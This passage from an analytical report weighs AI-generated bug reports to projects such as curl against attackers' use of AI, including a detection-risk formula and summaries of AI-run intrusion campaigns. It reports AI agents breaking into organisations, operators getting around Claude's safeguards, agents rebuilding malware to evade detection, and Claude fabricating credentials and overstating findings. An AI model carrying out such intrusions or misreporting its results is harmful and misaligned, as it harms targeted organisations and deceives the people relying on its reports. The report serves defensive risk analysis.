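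Skilled senders can do far better than the averages. A Microsoft team used an AI system to search the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and sent its developers 59 reports. Of these, 33 (56%) received CVE numbers and 38 led to fixes that the developers accepted (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). The team also built eight working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Like curl's 5%, the 56% is not a success rate per attempt, because the team chose what to send. It does show how much the person using the AI can affect the share of valid reports. Attackers don't file reports, so none of these figures measures how often they succeed.

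### Which remedies worked

Ending rewards did not keep the number of reports down at curl. Only eight arrived in February, but the project had also changed platforms at that time. *Daniel's week* (February 27, 2026) describes new reports coming in as soon as HackerOne reopened, and by April there were more than ever, although curl no longer paid for them. Quality improved, and the loss of careless reward-seekers may have helped. But AI models were also improving, and an informal poll by Stenberg found the same trend in more than two dozen other projects. At his conference talk in February, an audience member said that reports to their project had risen by 600% although it had never offered rewards.

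curl had already tried milder measures. When its form asked senders whether they had used AI, three or four admitted it before people stopped doing so. Banned senders could open new accounts the next day. Public criticism deterred some people, but not enough. Stenberg also considered a fee that the project would refund for proper reports, but thought it hostile for an open project, and curl had no means of collecting it.

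Other programs restrict who can submit. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, received over 30 reports in a month during the 2025–26 holidays, more than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that senders now need a minimum score based on their record. Newcomers without a score have to contact the team through a chat service. This stops people from getting around the minimum by opening another account, but it also makes reporting harder for a skilled researcher with a first finding.

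Bugcrowd's rule, described in *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, is easier on newcomers. It imposes a 30-day suspension and an identity check after ten invalid reports in a row. If each report has an independent chance of being valid, someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time has a 60% chance of reaching that limit with their first ten. The chance falls to 20% if 15% of their reports are valid, and to 6% if 25% are. The rule therefore affects mostly the worst senders, but each of them can take up ten reviews before it applies.

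A cap on the number of reports can also block a serious one. Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once. According to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, the Italian firm Bynario used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. Apple's system refused the report because Bynario had reached its limit. A cap works well only if researchers submit their most serious findings first, and they may not know which findings are most serious.

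Ellis accepts such limits as a temporary measure but thinks they are wrong in the long term, since a real vulnerability remains a risk whoever found it. In his view, wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting one can lose the program the bug and the researcher's future cooperation, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. By that reasoning, a program should tolerate many false reports to avoid missing one serious flaw, but it can do so only while it has enough people to read them.

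Requiring a reproducer screens out invented flaws, but curl's OSS Scanner batch showed that it doesn't screen out trivial ones. The requirement saves maintainers less time as invented reports become rarer.

AI triage has the most encouraging results so far, although they come from the company that sells it. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne received 130% more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that in October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. AI agents processed close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports with no security problem. If the agents took half of 2.3 times as many reports, people would have about 15% more to handle than a year before.

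HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its analysts on these simple cases. It sends a report back to a person if the researcher comments on the closure. But analysts now get a larger share of difficult reports, so their work probably grew by more than 15%. HackerOne also hired more analysts. If agents handled half of the reports at March's volume, they would process about 23,000 a month. If they wrongly closed 1% of those, more than 200 mistakes a month would be caught only if the researcher objected or the program's staff noticed.

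According to the same update, valid reports make up a growing share of the total. HackerOne also began requiring identity checks for bounty programs during the summer and gave customers more control over who can submit, so its figures do not isolate the effect of AI triage.

curl's latest measure spreads the work among more people. Since October 26, the project has asked for reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to go straight to its public bug tracker, where anyone can comment on them or propose a fix. Serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to use a minor flaw before users receive the fix. He says the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity, so most reports fall under the new policy.

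By late November, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. *Daniel's week* (November 21, 2026) links some of the growth to the public reports, which give newcomers something to fix. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their contributions, many of them written partly with AI. In October, the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time because some people were submitting changes they did not seem to understand. When OSS Scanner sent another 25 findings in early December, the maintainers put them aside until after the next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish (*Daniel's week*, December 5, 2026).

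## What failure and checking cost an attacker

The curl maintainers have to answer every report they accept. An attacker who uses AI to look for the same flaws can drop 19 worthless findings out of 20 without explaining why, and the one that works may be enough. If labor estimates are reduced for failure and checking based on data from maintainers and companies, the reductions could therefore be too large for attackers. But a failed attempt on a live target can expose the attacker, while a false report only takes up a maintainer's time.

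### Checking that an attacker can skip

At 5% precision, the curl team would spend 70 hours on 20 reports to confirm one vulnerability. Suppose an attacker with the same 20 findings tests them with a program on a private copy of the software, then spends only half an hour checking the one that works. Without the program, spending half an hour on every finding would still take only 10 hours. The attacker also doesn't need several colleagues to agree on a verdict, or to write a patch or an advisory.

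Attackers can also tolerate a stricter filter than a bounty program can, because if they discard a usable flaw by mistake, they can often use another.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a North Korean group that relied on volume in this way, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploit code for them worked. *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that a model used like this doesn't have to be reliable, as long as each try is cheap and people pick from the results that survive testing. It adds that attackers worry less about false positives because any damage happens on somebody else's network.

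Some attackers avoid paying for the computing as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on people it caught misusing Claude, describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys for AI services. In another case, a criminal's software searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed credentials and forwarded only the verified ones. The success rate per app was probably very low, but this added little labor because nobody had to read the failures.

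### When a failure raises the alarm

These savings depend on failures staying private. Suppose each attempt on a live target succeeds with probability p, the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d, and the attacker continues until one of the two happens. Let S be the chance of succeeding before being noticed. After a failure that nobody notices, the attacker is back at the starting point, so

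S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which rearranges to

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If the defender notices 10% of failures, an attacker who keeps retrying has about an 81% chance of succeeding before being noticed at a success rate of 30% per attempt, but only 34% at a success rate of 5%. Without detection, unlimited retries would eventually succeed in both cases.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1% of failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
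|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

The formula also gives the precision of an imperfect automatic checker, with d replaced by the share of bad outputs that the checker passes. In both cases, the search can end without a success, and it often does when successes are rare.

Detection and review time reduce an estimate differently. An organization can cover review time by hiring people or cut it with a better checker, but an attacker with free computing, unlimited staff and a perfect checker would still have only a 34% chance of reaching the target in the example. An analyst should therefore multiply the value of reaching the target by S and subtract the hours of human work separately. An attacker who is noticed can also lose tools and accounts needed for other targets.

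An attacker can, however, reduce the risk by spending time testing on their own machine first, where no defender can notice a failure. If testing raised the success rate on the live target from 5% to 30%, the chance of succeeding unnoticed would rise from 34% to 81%. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers were trying out AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their code more reliable before using it.

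The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the attacker's chance of succeeding unnoticed. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of all targets and never on the rest, its average success rate is 30%. The formula gives an 81% chance of succeeding unnoticed for that rate, but the average chance is actually 47%, because retries on the impossible targets only add to the risk of being noticed. Later failures are probably also more likely to be noticed than the first.

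Detection matters less to a criminal who will accept any victim. If an attacker retried each of 30 targets until an attempt succeeded or a failure was noticed, with a 5% success rate per attempt and 10% of failures noticed, the attacker would break into about ten on average. This assumes that an alarm at one target did not warn the others. If the first alarm ended the whole campaign, the average would be about half a success, however long the list of targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an example of this shared risk. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a single flaw unknown to the software's makers, but Google found it first and worked with the vendor, which may have prevented the attack.

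*Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) points out that reducing the labor per attempt also changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose AI cuts the labor per target from 40 hours to two, but less careful work lowers the chance of success from 81% to 34%. An attacker who ignored the cost of being caught could then break even on a target worth about an eighth as much as before, so many more organizations would be at risk despite the lower success rate.

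### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic considers the group Chinese state-sponsored and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

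People chose the targets. They also approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take. According to a shorter summary by Anthropic, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The full report compares Claude's working time with the human operator's in two parts of the operation. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2–10 minutes. In the second, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5–20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed 4–5% of the combined time. The higher figure of 10–20% may include choosing targets, building the software that directed Claude, and getting around its safeguards.

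If people did 10–20% of the work, each hour of theirs did the work of 5 to 10 hours without AI. That estimate doesn't subtract failed attacks, and most of the targets apparently held out. If a "handful" means five, the group succeeded against one target in six. A team working by hand would also have failed against some of the targets, but nobody knows how many. An analyst who subtracts only the AI's failures would therefore make the AI look worse than it was.

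Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to the report, the operators therefore had to validate every claimed result carefully, which remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these mistakes are easier to find than others. A program can test whether a credential works, although a defender might notice a failed test on a live system. Recognizing that a supposed secret is already public requires a person who knows the subject. Reviews of 2 to 20 minutes also seem too short for the careful validation that several hours of work would need. Either the operators did more checking at other times, or they let some mistakes through. The report doesn't include a count of false claims, so we can't calculate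 precision from it.

Anthropic, rather than one of the targets, noticed this campaign and banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. A company that supplies the AI can see successful attempts as well as failed ones, so the formula for S understates the risk for an attacker who depends on such a company.

### Less human work per target in 2026

By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating most of the operations that Anthropic described, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Counting this as 200 successes would greatly exaggerate the agents' success rate, because one intrusion gave access to all of that data.

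A Russian espionage group needed people mainly to refine the instructions for its AI agents. The agents monitored whether any security product recognized the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware when one did. Anthropic says this moves costs back onto defenders, at least in theory. In the formula, it lowers the attacker's cost of being noticed, because the attacker may be able to continue after an alarm.

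Attackers still often fell short in other cases in the report. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. That operation recorded a finding only after a second test confirmed working access. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organizations and obtained data or access from at least three. Anthropic describes those three but does not present them as a full count.

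Attackers need less skill than these groups had. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 AI agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from a server. The attacker often gave vague instructions and left Claude to work out the details, including whether the access it had gained was real. That is about 70 sessions per breached company, or about six hours of human work per breach if each session took five minutes of the attacker's attention. This is only a rough indication, because a session is not the same as an attempt and some sessions may have had nothing to do with the 14 companies.

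Google has made the strongest claim of autonomy. As of September it had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, but two months later it reported one. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that worked without a person at any stage of the intrusion. Someone still had to set it up, but that work does not grow with the number of targets. For example, ten hours of setup spread over 100 targets would be six minutes per target.

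This speed came with a greater risk of discovery, because such tools leave conspicuous traces. Removing human approval reduces R and may raise d, so an estimate that includes only the saved hours would overstate the benefit. The risk of discovery could fall, however. SC Media quotes security executive Nicole Carignan as saying that AI-enabled malware is easy to see today but will become easier to hide.

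Otto also says that after the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. An attacker would have had to test them before using them, much as maintainers have to test reports.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), thinks that government-backed groups keep an edge in long operations against chosen targets, while AI gives smaller criminal groups cheap access to work that once needed a specialist. The detection calculation is consistent with his view, because a long operation against one organization has to stay unnoticed throughout, whereas a criminal can set off many alarms and move on to other targets.

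### Hours and failures that incident reports leave out

None of these accounts measures the attackers' working time. Anthropic inferred the division of labor in the 2025 campaign from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it sees only what people do with Claude. An operator who spent a day reading stolen files, or checked Claude's claims with another company's model, would leave no record of that work in Anthropic's data.

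The cases are also a poor sample. Anthropic chose those in its September report because they were the most notable and novel, which favors successful and highly automated attacks. A broader study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But that figure does not show how much of an attack the AI carried out, and even this sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

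The study's more detailed data doesn't show how long each attacker worked either. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, about 17 per account, and sorted them using ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog has no category for an AI system directing an attack without human intervention. Two attackers could therefore have identical entries even if one worked for a week and the other for ten minutes.

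Incident reports omit campaigns that nobody detected, which could bias the evidence in either direction. Undetected attackers may have been more careful and more successful than those who were caught. Many others may have failed so early that no one thought the attempt worth recording. Anthropic could count how many of its own candidate vulnerabilities proved real because it had a list of them. Nobody has such a list of attacks, so incident reports cannot be used to estimate p or d.

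Records from the attackers' own computers could fill part of the gap. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many logs of prompts that malicious users of AI tools left behind. Researchers could use logs that also record the time of each prompt to estimate roughly how long a person was active and how often they had to correct the AI. The estimate would still miss work done outside the tool, and would cover only attackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them.
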